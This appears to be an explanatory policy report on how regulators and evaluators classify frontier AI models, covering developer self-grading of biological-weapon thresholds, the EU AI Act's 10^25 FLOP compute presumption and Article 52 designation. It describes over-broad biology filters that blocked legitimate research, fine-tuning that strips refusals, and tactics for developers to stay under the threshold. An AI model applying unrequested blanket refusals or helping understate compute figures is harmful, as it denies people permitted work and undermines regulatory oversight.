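# External classification of frontier AI models by regulators and independent evaluators

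## What it means for outsiders to classify a frontier model

External classification of an AI model means that someone other than its developer assigns it a risk status, reports test findings on it or grades it. This was rare until recently. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their own danger thresholds, tested their models against them and published their conclusions. Since 2023, legislators, government institutes and private evaluators have each taken on part of this work. It is still unclear whether their verdicts are more reliable than the developers' own.

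A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as writing code, reading contracts and answering questions about viruses. There is no agreed boundary for frontier models, and each law sets its own. Lawmakers often use a threshold of training compute, the total arithmetic that computers perform while the model learns from data. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 steps a second would take about 317 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips running nonstop would take less than twelve days. Compute is fairly easy to count, but it is only an indirect measure of danger, which depends on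 what the finished model can do.

### How a developer grades its own model

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the early versions, each capability level came with required safety and security measures, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains, and Anthropic committed to pausing development if it fell short. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, loosened the link between capability levels and these commitments. Anthropic still tests each model against thresholds and reports the results in a system card, a long document that it publishes with the model.

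Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, the lower one, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose absence is now the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team would no longer have to recruit one.

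Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities, largely by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, a model three weeks older. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in the older model. The Opus 5.5 classification therefore rests largely on the assessment of Mythos 5.1.

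The evidence is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Testers partly used a "helpful-only" version, which isn't trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. On two long tasks in planning how to acquire a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87; Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On a virology exam with images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did badly on a test of getting DNA orders past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, meeting every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic intends to retire that test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" CB-1 and that full confidence either way is hard to reach, so it applies the CB-1 label as a precaution.

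The evidence on CB-2 was mostly human opinion. Biology experts who worked through attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert. Of three chemists, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0. In a separate exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop fungus. Graders could not reliably tell plant-disease specialists' plans from general microbiologists', and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepted that generalists with the model had largely overcome the expertise gap in that scenario. This could be read as a sign of CB-2, but Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

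Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026, and Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a similar exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but objects that Anthropic does not say what higher number would have changed it, so the decision comes down to "vibes".

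The grade did not determine the safeguards either. Although Anthropic placed both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 below CB-2, it released them with biological safeguards that go beyond what it applies for CB-1 alone.

### Why self-classification invites bias

Self-classification is a developer's own judgement of which risk level its model has reached, under rules the developer wrote. This creates a conflict of interest, because the same ability can make a model both more valuable and more dangerous. A model that can do the work of a skilled virologist is worth more to a drug company but also poses a greater risk, and the developer wants it to be rated as highly capable but low-risk.

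Companies' marketing shows their incentive to seek a high capability grade. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic called Opus 5.5 its most powerful model to date. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, advertises the company's "most capable model class for cybersecurity and biology research" and explains further down that only vetted organisations may have it, because the same skills could do harm. Everyone else gets Claude Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

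A high risk grade costs money. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the model came out in June 2026, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older, weaker model. Some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In August the company rewrote the filter's rules and cut these diversions by about 85%. Governments can also impose costs. Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the US government approved.

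This matters mainly because the developer can influence the grade, since it chooses the test, runs it and interprets the result. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, though outside testers contributed and the company says their input feeds into its decisions. OpenAI has a similar mix. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two biology tests of GPT-6.2 that OpenAI designed itself and one from an outside firm, Sequitur Research.

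The developer can also change the threshold. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised CB-2, calling the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a service that tracks changes to company documents, the earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording concerns whether the model can replace world-leading specialists. In June Anthropic found that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had changed the threshold shortly before applying it to its own model, and no outsider had to agree. The timing does not prove anything about motive, and the new wording may well be better.

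However, a developer can evidently grade against its own interest. Anthropic gave its models the CB-1 label when it could have claimed uncertainty. In its August 2026 risk report, a periodic assessment of all its models together, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". The same report disclosed that bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months in one part of the company's work, and that Anthropic had downgraded its own February verdict. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) covered this embarrassing disclosure. These cases do not show that Anthropic always grades this way, since outsiders see only the cases that the company chooses to publish.

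### Four things an outsider can do

The phrase "external classification" covers four quite different activities, and they differ in who decides, on what evidence, and what happens next.

An outsider can assign a model a legal status using a metric that lawmakers chose in advance, without forming an opinion about the particular model. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The presumption holds unless the company produces enough evidence against it. It gives the model systemic-risk status, the AI Act's higher class, which brings extra duties for the company. The evidence for this classification is a count of the arithmetic operations used in training, and the company holds the records.

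An authority can instead decide to designate a particular model. The European Commission can give a model systemic-risk status on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, using criteria listed in an annex to the Act. The duties are the same as for a model over the compute threshold, but the Commission has to weigh a wider range of evidence and defend its decision. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for the designation of models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

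Testing is a weaker power. A government institute or private laboratory examines the model, often before release, and reports the results. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this work. It signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Tests provide a better kind of evidence than a compute count because they examine the model's own behaviour. But the agreements provide for evaluation and research, not permission to sell the model, and the developer usually decides what to do about a bad result.

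The last activity is reviewing and grading the developer's own claim. The outsider runs few or no tests and asks whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets rules for choosing outside reviewers of the company's risk reports and for their access, so the company under review writes the terms of the review. Anyone can also review a claim uninvited, using the public documents. Mowshowitz, for example, accepted Anthropic's CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.2 but rejected its claim that the model had not reached a separate threshold for automated research. Such a grade creates no duties, and any effect it has comes through the company's reputation and through officials who read it.

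Some laws include none of the four. California's SB 53, for instance, leaves the grading to the developer, which must publish and follow its own framework.

### Two ways to be wrong

One of the two errors a grader can make is to classify a dangerous model too low, so that it is released with too little protection. This would mostly harm people who neither sell nor buy the model, namely the victims of an attack and the public services that have to respond. The threat is real. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported.

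The other error is to classify a harmless model too high. The developer loses sales and time, and its customers lose a useful tool. Fable 5's blocked biology questions illustrate the harm, although an overly broad filter caused that problem and the underlying classification may have been right. Medical researchers are vulnerable in such cases because their legitimate work resembles dangerous work. Constantin notes that making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen.

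The grade someone gives a model can depend on which losses they would bear if the grade were wrong. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss from grading a dangerous model too low, and H the loss from grading a harmless one too high. A high grade has the lower expected loss when pL > (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p > H/(H + L). If L is 99 times H, anyone who counts all the losses should grade the model high once p passes 1%. A developer that bears all of H but only a tenth of L will wait until p passes about 9%. At 5%, the two disagree even though they have the same evidence and both are honest.

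The formula also applies to outsiders. A regulator takes the blame for a disaster and loses nothing when a harmless product stays off the market, so its threshold may be well below 1%. Moving the decision out of the company changes the direction of the likely error but does not by itself make the error smaller. Customers complain within days about a grade that is too high, while a grade that is too low can look correct until someone exploits it.

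### Chronology

- 2023: On 21 July seven companies give the White House voluntary safety commitments. On 19 September Anthropic adopts its first safety framework. On 30 October President Biden signs the executive order that leads to the US AI Safety Institute. In November Britain launches its own institute.
- 2024: On 21 May sixteen companies promise at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks. On 1 August the EU AI Act enters into force. In August the US institute signs testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
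- 2025: In June the US institute becomes CAISI. On 2 August the EU's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply. On 29 September California enacts SB 53.
- 2026: On 1 January SB 53 takes effect. On 24 February Anthropic adopts version 3.0 of its framework. In May CAISI signs agreements with three more companies, and on 26 May Anthropic revises CB-2. On 2 August the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin. On 22 September Anthropic releases Opus 5.5, and on 9 November Mythos 5.2. Executive Order 14409 also dates from this year.

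## Counting training compute: how the EU presumption of systemic risk is triggered

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. EU lawmakers chose training compute as a proxy because nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but the duties that come with it apply in the meantime.

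The Act gives little detail on which compute to count. Most of the rules for counting it come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### From the training plan to the notification

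A company has to reserve chips well before a large training run, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute the run will use. The Commission therefore expects the provider (the Act's term for the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name) to estimate the compute before the large pre-training run begins. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns general abilities from a mass of data. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after learning that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission may receive this notification months before the model is ready to test.

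A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep tracking its compute use, even after release. The European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as development of the same model. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later plans another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training, the model will exceed the threshold and the two-week notification period starts.

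The notification gives the compute figure to two significant digits (the Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25) and describes how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. The Commission allows an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate, so the true total in that example could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25, and the second digit adds little information. A provider that fails to submit a required notification may face a fine, and the Commission can still give the model systemic-risk status.

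### The arithmetic

Providers may use any method that is accurate enough, and the guidelines describe two. One starts from the hardware. The provider multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed (H) and the average share of that peak they achieved (U):

C = N × L × H × U

In one of the Commission's worked examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a model would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 23 days on ten thousand chips.

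The other method starts from the model. For many ordinary language models a short formula is close enough:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what the model has learned. D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

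Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute used to train AI models, lists the same figure.

The result is very different for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is sparse and uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With only the active parameters, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. With all 671 billion, it would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

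The lower figure is the right one. The guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, which would give the higher figure, but the Commission offers that formula only for some dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. For a sparse model, the provider must use the general method and count the operations that the chips actually perform. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the strongest openly available models of its time, and its compute alone would not have triggered a notification.

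Outsiders cannot repeat this calculation for most leading models, because few of their developers publish both numbers. Epoch AI had to estimate training compute for several Claude, GPT and Gemini models from their benchmark scores.

### What goes into the total

A provider generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates its parameters. This rule is in paragraphs 118 to 122 of the guidelines, in the annex, although the guidelines' cross-references point to paragraph 116. The table lists the main cases. Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. In distillation, a developer trains one model, often a small one, to imitate a "parent" model. A reward model is a separate model that scores answers during training.

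| Compute spent on | In the total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the provider keeps private | Yes, including samples it throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
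| Training reward models and similar helpers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |

If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so it cannot reduce the total by using a chip's faster low-precision mode.

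The list does not mention reinforcement learning, a large omission given how much developers now rely on it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. The parameter updates clearly count under the general rule. The attempts probably count too, since they contribute to the model's capabilities and resemble private synthetic data, which counts even when it is discarded. But a provider could argue that only the updates count. Generating attempts can take much of the compute in this kind of training, so for a model near the threshold, including them could decide whether it is presumed to pose systemic risk.

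### When another company changes the model

A company that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission also uses compute to indicate such a change. The company normally becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The limit is a fraction because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute when the model is larger.

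If the original model has systemic-risk status, the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. If the modifier does not know the original's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This has an odd result for the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3. A company that knew this figure could use 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to modify the model before it became a provider, which is fifteen times the amount that puts a new model in the systemic-risk class. For a company that could not find out or estimate the figure, the limit would be 46 times lower.

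Few companies come near either limit. When the guidelines were still a draft, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the AI Office (the Commission department that carries out these rules) assumed no existing modification would bring systemic-risk duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the limit is deliberately high so that most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's obligations.

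The rule's weakness is that a small amount of training can greatly change a model's risk. For example, fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it originally. In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre released six expert studies on classifying models, and one of them sets out an alternative way to judge modified models, based on how their behaviour has changed.

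### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that compute tracks capability well enough to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that a company can calculate it early and an outsider can check it. They do not think compute should determine which safeguards a model needs.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reaches a similar position for a different reason. It calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy" for risk because compute is a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute can still serve as an initial filter that leads to scrutiny and some precautions, but not as the basis for high-stakes decisions.

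Small developers, such as university groups and young companies, are also unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training a model that reached it cost tens of millions of euros at the time.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss the dangerous models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists some of the reasons. Better data, better optimisation and new model designs can all raise capability without extra compute. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds the legal objection that a compute threshold departs from the principle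 that regulation should not depend on a particular technology. It also warns that the threshold may soon become a poor proxy for risk.

Critics and defenders of the compute threshold both call compute an imperfect proxy, but they disagree about how fast it is getting worse and what should follow when a model crosses the threshold. If the threshold is only a filter, catching some harmless models is acceptable because a closer look will clear them. Missing dangerous models is worse, and efficiency gains make that error more likely. DeepSeek-V3 was already a good model in 2024 despite falling far below the threshold. In the EU, crossing the threshold also brings duties on evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity before any official has examined the model, so a poor proxy does more harm than it would if the only result were a closer look.

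### More models, same line

Epoch AI estimates that 33 publicly disclosed models were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and that another 22 were probably below that level but might not have been. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so today's total must be higher. Epoch classes only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For eight of the models it gives no number, and infers from each model's performance and its developer's resources that it reached the threshold.

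Estimates based on benchmark scores are rough. When Epoch tested its method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, which was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, although the class of models presumed to pose systemic risk was supposed to be small. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, frontier models took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train, and the EU had set its threshold at the bottom of that range. Grok-3, from early 2025, took 46 times the threshold. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is still in the class at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the other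 24 models for which Epoch gives a figure, only five are within a factor of ten of Grok-3's training compute.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. One reason to raise it is that the largest models have grown and the class is meant for the most advanced ones. But developers also get more capability out of each operation than they did in 2023, which is a reason to lower it if the threshold is supposed to track danger. Raising it to 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53, would have left only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 in the class, among the models with numerical estimates on Epoch's list.

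The Commission has so far left the threshold unchanged. In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments that September on an update. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to one, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The article also said that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. The European Commission's undated *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

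In the meantime, lawmakers have changed other parts of the Act. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes the amending regulation they adopted on 29 May 2026. The AI Act Service Desk's text of Article 51, current to 27 July 2026, still has the 10^25 threshold. In November, the Act's scientific panel met to plan its first work, on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not list the threshold among the topics.

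### Ways to stay under the line

A fixed compute threshold gives companies a reason to keep their training below it. Companies with the largest models have little to gain from this, since they would have to give up most of their compute. The incentive is strongest for a mid-sized developer whose next model would be slightly above the threshold.

Such a developer's simplest option is to stop training early. Cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.9 × 10^24 frees the company from the duties and probably makes the model only slightly less capable. The guidelines do not prevent this. They do count any training the developer adds later, and the Commission can still designate the model. But no one has to notify the Commission of a model below the threshold, so it would have to find the model itself. The official criteria for designation may also be delayed. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission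 sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal Commission document listed them among the rules the Commission had de-prioritised for the year.

If developers were stopping training early to stay under the threshold, models should cluster just below 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists a few there, including Llama-3 70B, Yi Lightning and Meta's video model Movie Gen. It also lists six between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, including Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, which would have stayed below the threshold if their developers had been trying to avoid it. Neither group is strong evidence, because the list ends before the EU duties began to apply in August 2025 and the compute estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2, which would blur any narrow cluster. A proper test would need training records from developers on both sides of the threshold.

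A developer can also use less compute on training and more on each answer. Models that reason at length before replying do better on hard problems, and writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 100 takes about a hundred times as much compute per answer. This compute is left out of the total because the Act counts only compute used to improve the model before deployment. The guidelines do not close this gap. Developers have moved compute in this direction. Because OpenAI's o1 and o3 work this way, Epoch does not try to estimate their training compute from their scores. But Epoch thinks both are above the threshold, and better answers are enough to explain why developers moved compute this way.

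Distillation is probably the widest gap, because the guidelines exclude all of the parent model's training compute. Suppose a company has a parent model the size of Llama 3.1-405B that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private training data. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the data takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, including the parent's, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold.

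The rationale for the exclusion is that a parent on the EU market already has systemic-risk status, and its provider already has to assess it. This is harder to apply to a parent that the company never releases. The Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product, but it is debatable whether teaching another model qualifies.

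Distillation is common, and it makes commercial sense because small models are cheaper to run. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini fall below the threshold because of their size, but does not suggest that OpenAI made them small because of the EU rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training did not involve any larger or more expensive model.

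Two companies could instead share the training. The European Commission's rules already cover the obvious ways to do this. Training that a contractor does on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own, and a company that merges several models must add up the compute of all of them. But one company could still train a model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and release it, and an independent company could then train it further with 3.2 × 10^24, slightly less than a third of the original compute. The resulting model has taken 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, yet under the normal test neither company has a systemic-risk model. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the second company had changed the model significantly. The AI Office's assumption that no existing modification was large enough for systemic-risk duties does not rule out this manoeuvre, because the second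 company's modification stays below the one-third limit.

A provider that has already trained its model can still choose a favourable estimate. Under the 30% tolerance, it could estimate its total at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.28 × 10^25, and would then have no duty to notify. A small change to one input in the hardware formula is enough, such as assuming that the chips ran at 39% of their peak speed when they ran at 50%. The guidelines limit this somewhat, since the estimate must reflect the provider's best judgement and the provider must document its assumptions. They do not require an outside check before the provider decides that it is under the threshold.

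Outsiders would struggle to detect an understated estimate, because their own errors are usually larger than 30%. For example, estimates for Inflection-2.5, a 2024 model, vary with the assumption used. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch nevertheless lists the model at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, because it outperforms an earlier model from the same company that was trained with that much compute.

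## Contesting the EU status, and designation by the Commission

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission can place a model in that class even if it never crossed the threshold. The Commission does not appear to have published a decision of either kind, so outsiders cannot yet tell how strictly it applies the rules.

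### Arguing a model out of the class

A provider that contests its model's systemic-risk status must do so in the same notification that reports the training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider can argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them but they create no systemic risk in this case.

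Denying that the model has high-impact capabilities is the more promising argument, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof. It should submit the model's scores on standard benchmarks or, if training is unfinished, a forecast of them, which can be extrapolated from smaller training runs (a scaling analysis). The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to include any other information relevant to the model's capabilities. Its examples are the model's architecture and number of parameters, the amount of training data and how the provider filtered it, the training techniques, the types of input and output, the tools the model will use, and the length of text it can take in at once.

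A provider contesting the status submits its arguments with its notification. The notification can be due before training starts, so the provider may have to show that a model will be weak before the model exists.

The Commission then asks whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The guidelines do not define "manifestly", but the word suggests that close cases go against the provider. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. It also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of escaping the classification than one trained with ten times as much.

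Admitting a model's capabilities while denying its risk looks much harder. The obvious argument is that the provider has good safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons, but the Commission rejects this in advance. It says a model with safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duty to reduce that risk. One practical reason to agree is that if safeguards took a model out of the class, the provider would no longer be legally required to keep them working, and safeguards do lapse, as Anthropic's bioweapon filters did. The guidelines give no example of an argument of this kind that would succeed.

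Before it rejects a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision and let it respond. The provider can also see the Commission's file, except for other parties' confidential information. The Commission must give reasons for its decision either way.

The duties apply from when a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, and they continue while the Commission considers the provider's challenge. A provider that wins is released only when the Commission notifies it, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. A provider therefore cannot delay the duties by filing a hopeless argument, but one with a good argument must keep complying for as long as the Commission takes to decide.

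A provider that successfully contests its model's status must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, if it learns that they will, or if it finds out that its original information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. For example, if the Commission accepted that a model was weak partly because it would work without tools, the provider would probably have to notify again if it later planned to let the model browse the web and run code. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can also designate the model by the separate route below.

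### Bringing a model into the class

If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can designate it anyway, and the provider's duties date back to when the model met the condition. The Commission can also designate a model under the compute threshold if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider. This power is meant for models like DeepSeek-V3, a strong model that fell under the threshold.

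The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. An alert does not bind the Commission, which "may" designate the model. In either case the Commission has to consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*:

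- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, including how many tasks it can perform without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
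- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

The annex does not weight the criteria and sets a minimum only for reach. The Commission can change the criteria by delegated act. In an answer about AI agents, the Commission said that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". This suggests that it is concerned with what a model does once connected to other software, which a compute count cannot measure. When designating a model, the Commission can also use evidence that did not exist at the time of notification. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market.

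Unlike the other criteria, reach measures popularity, so a mediocre model built into a widely used office program could score highly on it. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a Joint Research Centre study that would use the number of people using a model as a possible indicator of systemic risk. The Act is unclear on whether reach alone would be enough, because its definition of systemic risk requires high-impact capabilities, while the recital mentions reach as an alternative to them. A company designated mainly for its user numbers could use that discrepancy to challenge the designation in court.

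A designated provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months to ask again. A provider that wants to argue that the designation was wrong from the start would have to go to the EU's courts instead.

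Article 52 gives a right to reassessment to providers whose models the Commission designated under the annex, but not to those whose models entered the class through training compute. If two equally capable models fell behind their rivals, the provider of the designated model could apply to have it removed from the class, while the other provider might have to wait for the Commission to raise the threshold.

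### What the Commission has made public

Under Article 52(6), the Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic-risk status is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No list appears to be public. In late October 2026, almost 15 months after the duties began to apply, the Commission's page for the article did not link to one. The Commission's general questions and answers explain how to contest the status but do not mention any provider that has tried. Cornelißen (2026), citing the German technology site heise, reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say at a press briefing on 11 September 2026 which model versions are available in the EU.

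Trade secrets could justify part of this silence, because providers notify the Commission so early that a complete list would reveal unannounced models to competitors. That reason does not seem to apply to the names of models already on sale.

Even a complete list would not tell outsiders why a model is missing from it. The model might be below the threshold, or its provider might have successfully argued against classification or never notified the Commission. Publishing the decisions that accept providers' arguments, with confidential details removed, would show which models were left off for that reason, but Article 52 does not require it.

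### Scoring capability directly

The Act also allows the Commission to measure high-impact capabilities directly, with "indicators and benchmarks", but it does not name any. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining several test results into one number and comparing it with a reference model's score. The Joint Research Centre released this external study in October 2025, but the study does not represent the Commission's position.

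The proposal's worked example covers 33 models and four tests. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, each with ten options. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH level 5 is the hardest part of a mathematics test, and HumanEval is a set of programming tasks. The full proposal adds two tests made up of longer software and machine learning tasks.

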